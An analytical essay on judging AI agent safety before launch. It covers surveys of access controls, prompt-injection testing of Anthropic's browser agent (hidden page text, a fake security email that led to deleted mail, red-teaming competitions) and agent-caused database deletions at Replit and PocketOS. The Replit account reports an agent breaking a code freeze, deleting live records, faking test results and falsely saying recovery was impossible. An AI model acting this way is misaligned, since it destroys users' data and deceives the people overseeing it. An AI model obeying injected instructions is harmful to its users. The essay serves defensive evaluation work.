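Pitts (2026), in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, asserts that narrow access "can reduce" incident rates by up to 4.5 times, but a single round of interviews can't show that narrow access caused the gap. A company that lets AI reconfigure its servers must grant it more access, and has more ways to suffer an incident, than one that uses AI to search its own documents. Teleport's definition of AI covers both uses. The company compared the factors one at a time and reports no comparison between companies that use AI equally heavily or work in the same industry.

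Respondents also judged for themselves whether an AI system had too much access, and nobody inspected the permissions. They already knew whether they had had an incident, and an owner whose system has deleted something important is much more likely to decide that it had too much access.

By contrast, Harness found no single security control that went with fewer incidents. Organisations with and without each control differed by only a few percentage points. This may be partly because Harness counted organisations with at least one incident, a measure that changes little when incidents are frequent. If incidents happened at random and averaged four per company per year, 98% of companies would have at least one in a year. A control that halved the average would lower that share only to 86%. Harness doesn't list the controls it compared, so narrow permissions may not have been among them.

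The case for narrow permissions doesn't depend on either survey, because a hard limit, such as the $100 cap in the kitchenware shop's payment tool, holds whatever the agent does. But the limit prevents only the harm it blocks, and the agent can still pay a hundred wrong refunds of $50. The cap is no evidence that total incidents will fall by three-quarters.

### Why a correlation would not settle it

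Suppose Harness published its split tomorrow, and companies with a fixed launch standard had fewer incidents. There would still be good reasons for doubt.

The companies behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Teleport sells access control and found that access was the strongest predictor. AvePoint sells an agent management platform, and its report presents such platforms as critical infrastructure. This matters even if the sponsors invented nothing, because they choose which questions to ask and which of the many possible comparisons to announce. Harness deserves some credit for publishing a null result about security controls, but a finding that no single control is enough also suits a company that sells a platform covering many stages of a release.

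Companies that run careful launch checks also differ from the rest in other ways. They may have better engineers, better logs, older and more cautious managers, or fewer agents. The same problem arose with the South Carolina hospitals that volunteered for a surgical checklist programme.

Incidents can also lead companies to add checks. AvePoint found that 95.5% of organisations had acted on security concerns about agents in the previous year, and 54.8% had added human oversight. If a survey records both incidents and controls at the end of the year, the companies that had incidents will be the ones with new controls, so the controls will look harmful.

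Before-and-after figures can also mislead. AvePoint cites World Economic Forum research in which the share of organisations formally assessing AI tools' security before deployment rose from 37% to 64%. Over roughly the same period, AvePoint's own figure for breaches involving generative AI rose from 75.1% to 89.5%. This doesn't show that security assessments cause breaches, because employees' access to AI tools also grew a great deal and the two sets of figures come from different samples.

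The hardest problem with these surveys is that companies can only report the incidents they notice, so careful companies can report more incidents than careless ones even when they have fewer. In an invented example, 1,000 companies check their agents carefully and 1,000 don't. In a given year, 40% of the careful companies and 60% of the careless ones have an incident. The careful companies keep good logs and notice 90% of the time, so 360 of them report an incident. The careless ones notice half the time, so 300 report one.

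| | True rate | Chance of noticing | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Careless companies | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The careful companies are a third less likely to have an incident, but they report incidents more often in the survey, at 36% compared with 30% for the careless companies. With these true rates, the survey ranks the two groups wrongly whenever the careless companies notice fewer than 60% of their incidents. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of the reported rates more precise.

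How well companies detect incidents is unknown, but there is reason to think many do it badly. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low confidence or none. In its survey for Token Security, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know they had, and a company can't report what an agent did if it doesn't know the agent exists.

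Differences in detection may also explain why, in Teleport's survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others. Teleport takes the gap as a warning that companies can feel secure when they aren't. That may be right, but confident companies might also watch their systems more closely or use more AI. The survey data can't separate these explanations.

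### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would give every team the same monitoring and change only the launch check. For example, a large company could run one with 40 teams that build agents. For the first three months, the only change would be identical logging for all the teams, with the same central staff reviewing the logs. Ten teams chosen by lottery would then have to put every new agent and every major update through the checklist and a launch gate. Ten more would join every three months until all 40 were using it. The Norwegian surgical trial introduced its checklist in much the same way.

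Because teams start using the checklist at different times, the researchers can compare teams with and without it in the same month. This matters because a new model may arrive halfway through the study and change every team's breach rate at once. Assigning the order at random keeps the keenest teams from choosing to go first. A staggered start is also easier to defend than permanently withholding the checklist from half the company, particularly since many companies have no fixed standard today.

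The details decide whether the result is worth having:

- The researchers should fix the definition of a breach in advance, and the people who classify each event shouldn't know whether the team was using the checklist.
- They should count breaches per 10,000 tasks in production as well as per team, because a gate that blocks most launches would reduce breaches simply by leaving fewer agents at work.
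- They should plant harmless fake incidents in the logs of every team. If reviewers find 90% of them in one group and 50% in the other, the monitoring wasn't equal after all.
- They should analyse teams by the date on which the lottery told them to start, including teams that ignored the checklist or filled it in after launch.
- They should record what each team tested and how often the gate stopped a release. Keith Mann, Harness' head of research, recommends asking companies when their gate last blocked anything, in *Organizations Are Confident Their Agents Are Behaving. But They Can't Check*.

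Teams would still talk to each other, so those waiting for the checklist might start using it early. That would make the measured effect too small, so it would be better to randomize whole departments than neighbouring teams.

The biggest obstacle is the number of breaches required. With equal amounts of agent work in the two conditions, the researchers would need about 200 breaches in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall at the usual standard of significance. In practice they would need more, because breaches cluster within teams. A single company is unlikely to have that many serious breaches, and one that did would probably act before the study ended. Several companies could pool their results, or the researchers could count smaller events, such as attempted refunds that the payment tool rejected for exceeding the cap. These are far more common and harmless, but a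 checklist that reduces them might do little about the rare failure that empties an account.

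## Attack tests before the release of a browser agent

The company surveys could not compare breach rates with and without a launch check. Anthropic made a narrower comparison in 2025, when it attacked its own browser agent with and without new safeguards. The agent, Claude for Chrome, is an extension that lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. The safeguards roughly halved the attacks' success rate before the public pilot began. Within a year Anthropic reported a success rate of zero, but on a different test.

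### An instruction hidden in a recipe

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a recipe for lentil soup. The owner of the site has added a line of white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to suggest a banana as a garnish. The user can't see the line, but the agent can because it reads the page's underlying text. If the prompt injection works, the summary suggests a banana, and the user assumes the suggestion is part of the recipe.

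The trick works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, an old problem in computer security. (CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute when it published the work in January 2025.) The agent has to infer which sentences are instructions from their wording and context, and the attacker can choose wording that misleads it.

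A web page could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives two reasons why browser agents are especially exposed to such attacks. Any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an injection, and an agent that follows one can take many kinds of action, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

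### What Anthropic tested before the pilot

Anthropic announced a pilot of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company tested the agent with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Since 11.2% isn't a whole number of cases out of 123, Anthropic probably ran at least some cases more than once and counted runs.

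In one of the tests, an email posing as a security notice from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted. Claude deleted them without checking with the user. With the new safeguards, it identified the email as likely phishing and left the mailbox alone. This shows a launch check at its best, because testers found a specific way to make the agent destroy data and Anthropic blocked it before any pilot user could lose a mailbox.

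As safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the model's standing instructions about sensitive data and began testing classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. It also blocked the agent from whole categories of sites, including financial services. Users could choose which sites the agent could visit, and the agent asked for permission before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

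Anthropic ran all its attack tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which the agent asks for fewer confirmations. A pilot user who read every request carefully would have faced a lower risk than the 11.2% attack success rate measured in that mode. It is hard to say how much lower, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily.

The testers also tried four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in the title of a tab. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. This is a good result, but Anthropic had aimed some of its work at these specific attacks. The result shows that the safeguards work against them, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new types of attack.

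Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents made sense without completely reliable protection. He has a point about the autonomous mode, since failing against one attack in nine is a poor result for a security measure. But every test case contained an attack, and most web pages presumably don't, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that something goes wrong in an ordinary browsing session. Calculating a yearly breach rate would also require knowing how often users encounter injections, and Anthropic gave no estimate of that.

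Anthropic didn't consider the result good enough for a general release either, so it staged the launch, starting with a pilot to find attacks the testers had missed. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, asked for participants whose set-ups weren't safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites. It also conceded that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice.

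### What changed before the wider release

Later that year, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. It had trained the model on simulated web pages containing prompt injections and rewarded it for refusing to follow the injected instructions. It had also improved the classifiers and changed what happens after they detect an attack. Its red team kept probing the agent for new weaknesses.

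Anthropic gave a rate of about 1% for the new version. This figure and the 11.2% come from different tests, so they don't show that the agent became eleven times safer. For the 1% figure, Anthropic used a new automated attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The fair comparison is with the original launch configuration, which did worse against the same attacker. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

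The announcement gave no breach rate from the pilot, so the evidence for the wider release was again a set of attacks that Anthropic had made. This set was better than the first, but results in the laboratory could still differ from results on the web.

### The same model with several rates

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a document that describes how the company tested the model before release. The 2026 cards contain further browser figures.

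| Published | What Anthropic tested | Browser test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | – | about 1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 0% |
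| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

Some of the improvement in the right-hand column is surely real. In the July test, Anthropic attacked Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the same 129 environments, and Opus 5 resisted far better even without safeguards. The safeguards in the 2026 tests are also stronger than those of 2025. They combine probes, which inspect what the agent has just read, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

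But the middle of the table shows how much the tests had changed. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse in July 2026 than the pilot version had eleven months earlier. The attacks had probably improved, since it is unlikely that Anthropic's models had become easier to trick.

The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current one. Anthropic retested Opus 5 for that card, so there are two sets of results for Opus 5, two months apart. All the results below are from tests without the safeguards against prompt injection.

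| Test of Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, per attempt | 3.70% | 2.09% |
| Coding, original attacker, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, per attempt | – | 90.93% |
| Outside benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The browser rate fell because Anthropic had replaced the set of environments. The rate on the outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, more than doubled after Gray Swan introduced nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

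The coding results changed for a different reason. Anthropic's recent models have filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when a filter blocks a request, an older model answers it. The September tests were the first to include this arrangement. In the coding test, Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. In the browser test of Fable 5.1, 20 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards worked against Opus 4.8 after it had taken over. The misuse filters had slightly increased the risk of hijacking, which Anthropic could discover only by testing the product as users would encounter it.

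Gray Swan also trained a stronger automated attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. In coding scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without the probes, and 18.21% succeeded with them on. In both cases, at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes the conditions as highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test. That's fair, and most criminals won't have this advantage. Even so, a reader of the July card alone would have put the model's attack success rate in coding at about half a percent.

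The zeros in the browser column also call for caution. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but noted that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. No success in 1,100 attempts is strong evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, though the true success rate could still be slightly above zero. More importantly, the testers behind the September figures developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then replayed them against the newer ones, so nobody had tuned the attacks to the safeguards that stopped them.

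### Attacks written for the model

CAISI measured how much such tuning matters. It used AgentDojo, a free test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time.

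The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

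The attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% on the same model only because more effort went into the attacks. A company that runs a standard, downloaded set of attacks and records 11% has measured how well its agent resists older attacks.

CAISI also compared results across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a harmful program. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rates and the potential damage varied widely between tasks. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because the consequences would be serious. Running the harmful program was worse, because it had a high success rate and could give the attacker access to the user's whole computer. A single overall threshold is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether to launch. A company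 might accept an agent that sends a harmless email in 2% of attacks but refuse to launch one that lets files be stolen in 0.2%.

### What a low rate means after many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

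1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula gave about 63% for the kitchenware shop's refund agent, with p = 1% and k = 100. The table applies it to the 11.2% from the pilot tests, the 1% from the wider release, and 0.08%. Anthropic put the rate for Opus 4.8 below 0.08% in its safety advice to Chrome users.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
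| 11.2% | 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |

By this calculation, the reduction from 11.2% to 0.08% helps a lot against an attacker who tries ten times, but much less against one who can send a thousand emails for free.

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed, though, because real attempts are not independent. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% success rate would have reached almost 100%. VentureBeat reported similar figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a test where the agent controls a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%, although the formula again predicts near certainty. With safeguards,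 the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

An average success rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. If an injection works 10% of the time on ten of an agent's 100 tasks and never on the other ninety, the average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has broken nearly all of the ten weak tasks and none of the others. The share of broken tasks is therefore about 10%, not the 63% expected if every task had a 1% rate.

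Anthropic's July results follow this pattern. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If the ten attempts in each of the 129 environments had been independent, about 40 environments would have had at least one successful attack, but only 11 did. In those 11, attacks succeeded in more than 40% of attempts. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 126 environments with at least one successful attack, but in the test there were 81.

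This clustering hinders an attacker with a single target, because most targets will resist however often he tries, but it may help an attacker with a thousand targets. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises it. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one user in a hundred is compromised, or that 99 attacks never work and the hundredth works on everybody. In the second case, the attacker only has to find the working attack once and can then reuse it.

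Learning has the opposite effect, since a person can rewrite an attack that has failed. The attack success rate in CAISI's tests rose from 11% to 81% through this kind of work, and a company can't predict the size of such an increase by repeating old attacks, however many times it does so.

Detection also matters, and a company has some control over it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked. Then the attacker succeeds before being blocked only about 9% of the time, even with no limit on the number of attempts. Detecting failed attacks and blocking the attacker can therefore help a company more than halving the success rate. But the calculation assumes that the block holds, and an attacker who can open a new email account every minute is hard to block.

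### Public competitions

Prize competitions are one way to get attackers who learn. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every kind of task the organisers set.

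*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that about 3.4% of attack attempts succeeded. It also gives an average of 12.7% per user session, so the success rate depends on what is counted. The session results also show why browser agents are a hard case. Attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. Common approaches included text disguised as the operator's instructions, the model's own reasoning or the start of a new session.

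The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed in nearly all the tasks. These attacks had already worked before, so a beginner would need longer to develop their own, but could copy existing ones. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. A year later, the collection had become too easy for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic stopped reporting results on it. A pre-release test that still relied on it would now pass almost any of those models.

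*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which focused on hidden instructions and set the attackers a harder goal. They had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in almost every scenario, give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the wider release of Claude for Chrome, to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

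Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.4% in the first competition. The models, the scenarios and the definition of success had all changed, so the two rates don't show whether agents had improved. The range between models is more informative, because a company could cut its agent's exposure to these attacks by a factor of 17 by choosing a different model. That is a larger reduction than the safeguards achieved before the 2025 pilot.

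Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The participants could read the entire conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and few real attackers know that much. But the participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges with the agent. A few skilled people also influenced the results disproportionately, so the averages partly reflect who took part and which models they chose.

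For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end of the competition. The curve would have flattened if attackers had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. At Opus 4.5's success rate of 0.5%, another thousand attempts would have produced about five more successes.

The organisers also tried successful attacks on models other than the ones they were written for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This affects how to interpret Anthropic's zeros. Attacks that testers developed against Opus 4.7 are a fair test of a model of similar strength or weaker, but they are likely to understate what a determined attacker could do against a newer, more robust model with safeguards the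 testers never faced.

Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several more rounds up to August 2026. Reflection, an AI developer, is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for prompt injections against production agent harnesses. Earlier rounds tested models in simulated workplaces, but participants in the bounty attack the software that customers use, including any safeguards around the model. A company with a browser agent would learn more from a few weeks of such testing than from another thousand runs of its own old attacks, provided that it fixes what the attackers find and then invites them back.

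## A coding agent that deleted a live database

An agent can destroy data even when no attacker has tricked it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of its user, Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription.

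### Lemkin's nine days on Replit

Lemkin was enthusiastic at first. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's agent tested some of its own work. By 18 July Lemkin was complaining that it hid bugs behind invented data and gave false reports about a unit test (an automated check of one small part of a program), which meant he could no longer use the agent's tests to judge the app.

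Lemkin had also ordered a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, after some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

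The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, claiming that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback included database changes. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's answer, as Nolan reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025).

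When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and destroyed months of work. This confession, which was widely repeated in news reports, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model's explanation of its earlier actions is newly generated text and can be wrong. The app was only about nine days old, so "months of work" is doubtful. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

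### One database for development and live use

Software teams normally keep at least two environments, development and production. They try out changes on test data in development before moving them to production. Many teams add a third, staging, which is a close copy of production for final checks. If a programmer deletes the wrong table in development, the team loses only test data.

Replit apps used the same database for development and production, the company acknowledged in an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. Lemkin hadn't realised this. In a statement reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible.

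Lemkin had no sandbox. He was building and testing an unfinished app on live records, probably without knowing it. A better model might have made a deletion less likely, but any mistake it made would still have affected live data.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced several changes within days. The table gives the likely effect of each on the July deletion.

| Change | Likely effect | Reason |
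|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Prevented it | The agent's commands would have reached only the development data |
| Planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them | Prevented it, if Lemkin had been using the mode | The agent would have had no means of deleting anything |
| Staging environments | None by themselves | A rehearsal space protects live data only if the agent can't reach the live data too |
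| Better backups and one-click restore | Repaired it | Rollback already worked, so this mostly makes recovery easier |
| Forcing the agent to search Replit's documentation | Helped the repair | The agent might have told Lemkin about rollback |

Unlike these changes, a rule requiring approval before an agent deletes more than, say, ten live records would have limited the size of the deletion.

Separating the development and production databases matters most. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database first, and the developer has to move them into production manually. That gives a person a chance to stop a bad change, although someone who can't read code may not recognise one. SaaStr expected Replit to move existing apps to the new system automatically. But Replit's documentation still has instructions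 for users of some older apps to create a separate production database when they publish, so those users should check whether they have one.

Lemkin doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze. He is right that it can't protect an app while the agent is working on it. If the user wants the agent to fix one page but leave the database alone, a mode that blocks all changes would block the fix too.

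### Instructions and enforced permissions

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, like a refund cap written only in the kitchenware agent's instructions, so the model could still produce a command that broke it. An enforced permission, such as read-only access, makes the database reject deletion commands. Replit now connects the agent's working sessions to the development database, and, according to its documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

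Repeating an instruction may make a model more likely to follow it, but it doesn't change what the model has permission to do. Even an agent that almost always obeys a rule will probably break it eventually if the rule applies often enough.

Permissions block useful actions along with harmful ones. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user who found the new separation annoying asked how to go back to the old way. Another user suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would remove the separation's protection and restore the original fault.

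An agent still needs instructions for anything that permissions can't express. Database permissions can stop it from deleting customer records, but they can't identify which of two similar records is the duplicate.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

A staging environment did not prevent a coding agent from deleting the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the 24 April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production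 database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, counters that the company offered tokens limited to as little as one environment of one project, and that this one had the broadest access possible. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because limiting a token to one environment doesn't limit what it can do there. Crane would presumably have needed a production token to manage the domains of a live service, and that token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

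The two also differ over the backups. Crane wrote that they had disappeared with the volume, because Railway stored them in the same place, and that his latest usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster copies off-site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy his team used.

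Deletions from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Eleven days earlier, another customer trying to fix a storage conflict had deleted the wrong volume the same way, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

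Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that this shouldn't be possible and wrote, "We have evals for this." Cooper didn't say what those evaluations covered. Abdelwahab mentions continuous tests of Railway's own agent, but PocketOS was using another company's agent, which used the programming interface directly. Testing one agent can't establish that a system is safe from every other agent that connects to it.

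Crane concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". He had given the agent explicit safety rules, and when he asked for an explanation, it listed the ones it had broken. He is angry with both vendors and considering legal action, so his account isn't neutral, but Abdelwahab confirms the main facts.

### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon and the press disagree about the cause of the Amazon incident. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon cloud service went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't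 needed it.

Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected only a cost-tracking service for cloud customers in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

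These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that Kiro had the engineers' permissions. The excessive access made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper is right, the agent then chose to delete the environment. Amazon's comparison with manual action would be more convincing with evidence that an engineer with the same access would have made the same choice. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which makes sense on either account.

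The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". The Decoder reports more narrowly that the incident did not affect a customer-facing service. It may have been a purely internal failure, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

### Weaker reports

Newer models haven't ended these accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. The security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't show how often agents cause it, because the number of agents in use is missing.

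Some reports of AI agents deleting data are wrong. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole edited series of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 still had the raw footage but had to postpone the show to 2027.

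### What a pre-launch list would have caught

Four ordinary checklist items cover most of what went wrong in the three main cases.

| Case | Separate environments | Narrow credentials | Backups out of the agent's reach | Approval for irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Rollback worked, so the loss was temporary | Would have prevented it if Lemkin had refused |
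| PocketOS | In place, but the token worked across them | Would have prevented it, if the token had allowed only domain changes | Railway recovered the data, but only after days of disruption | Would probably have prevented it |
| Amazon | Unclear | Would probably have prevented it, on Amazon's account | Little help against an outage | Might have prevented it if the reviewer had seen the danger |

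Asking the questions would not have been enough, because Lemkin and Crane would have given the wrong answers in good faith. Lemkin assumed his databases were separate. Crane had a staging environment and backups, and believed his token could only manage domains.

A trial in a clean sandbox would probably have missed the PocketOS fault too, since the dangerous token was in a file that nobody would have thought to copy into the sandbox. The checks have to take place on the real set-up, with harmless material:

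- Add an obviously fake record in development and see whether it appears in the live app.
- List every credential on the machine where the agent will run, including those in unrelated files, and find out what each one can do.
- Restore a backup without the agent's help, and time it.
- Have the agent try to delete something worthless, and confirm that the system holds the request until a person approves it.

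Approval depends on a reviewer paying attention at the right moment. With Railway's 48-hour delay, somebody only has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him ample time to undo the deletion. But a delay works only for actions that can wait. The kitchenware shop could delay a database deletion for two days without much trouble, but customers would soon complain if it delayed every refund that long.

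## Estimating failures in live use from test results

An agent can pass a thousand tests without deleting anything important and still delete a live database in its first month of real use. But a clean test record makes it easy to calculate an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose an agent fails in an unknown share p of its runs, and testers see no failure in n independent runs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

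p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is close once n is more than a few dozen.

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.3%. If people use the agent 100,000 times a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day.

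| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

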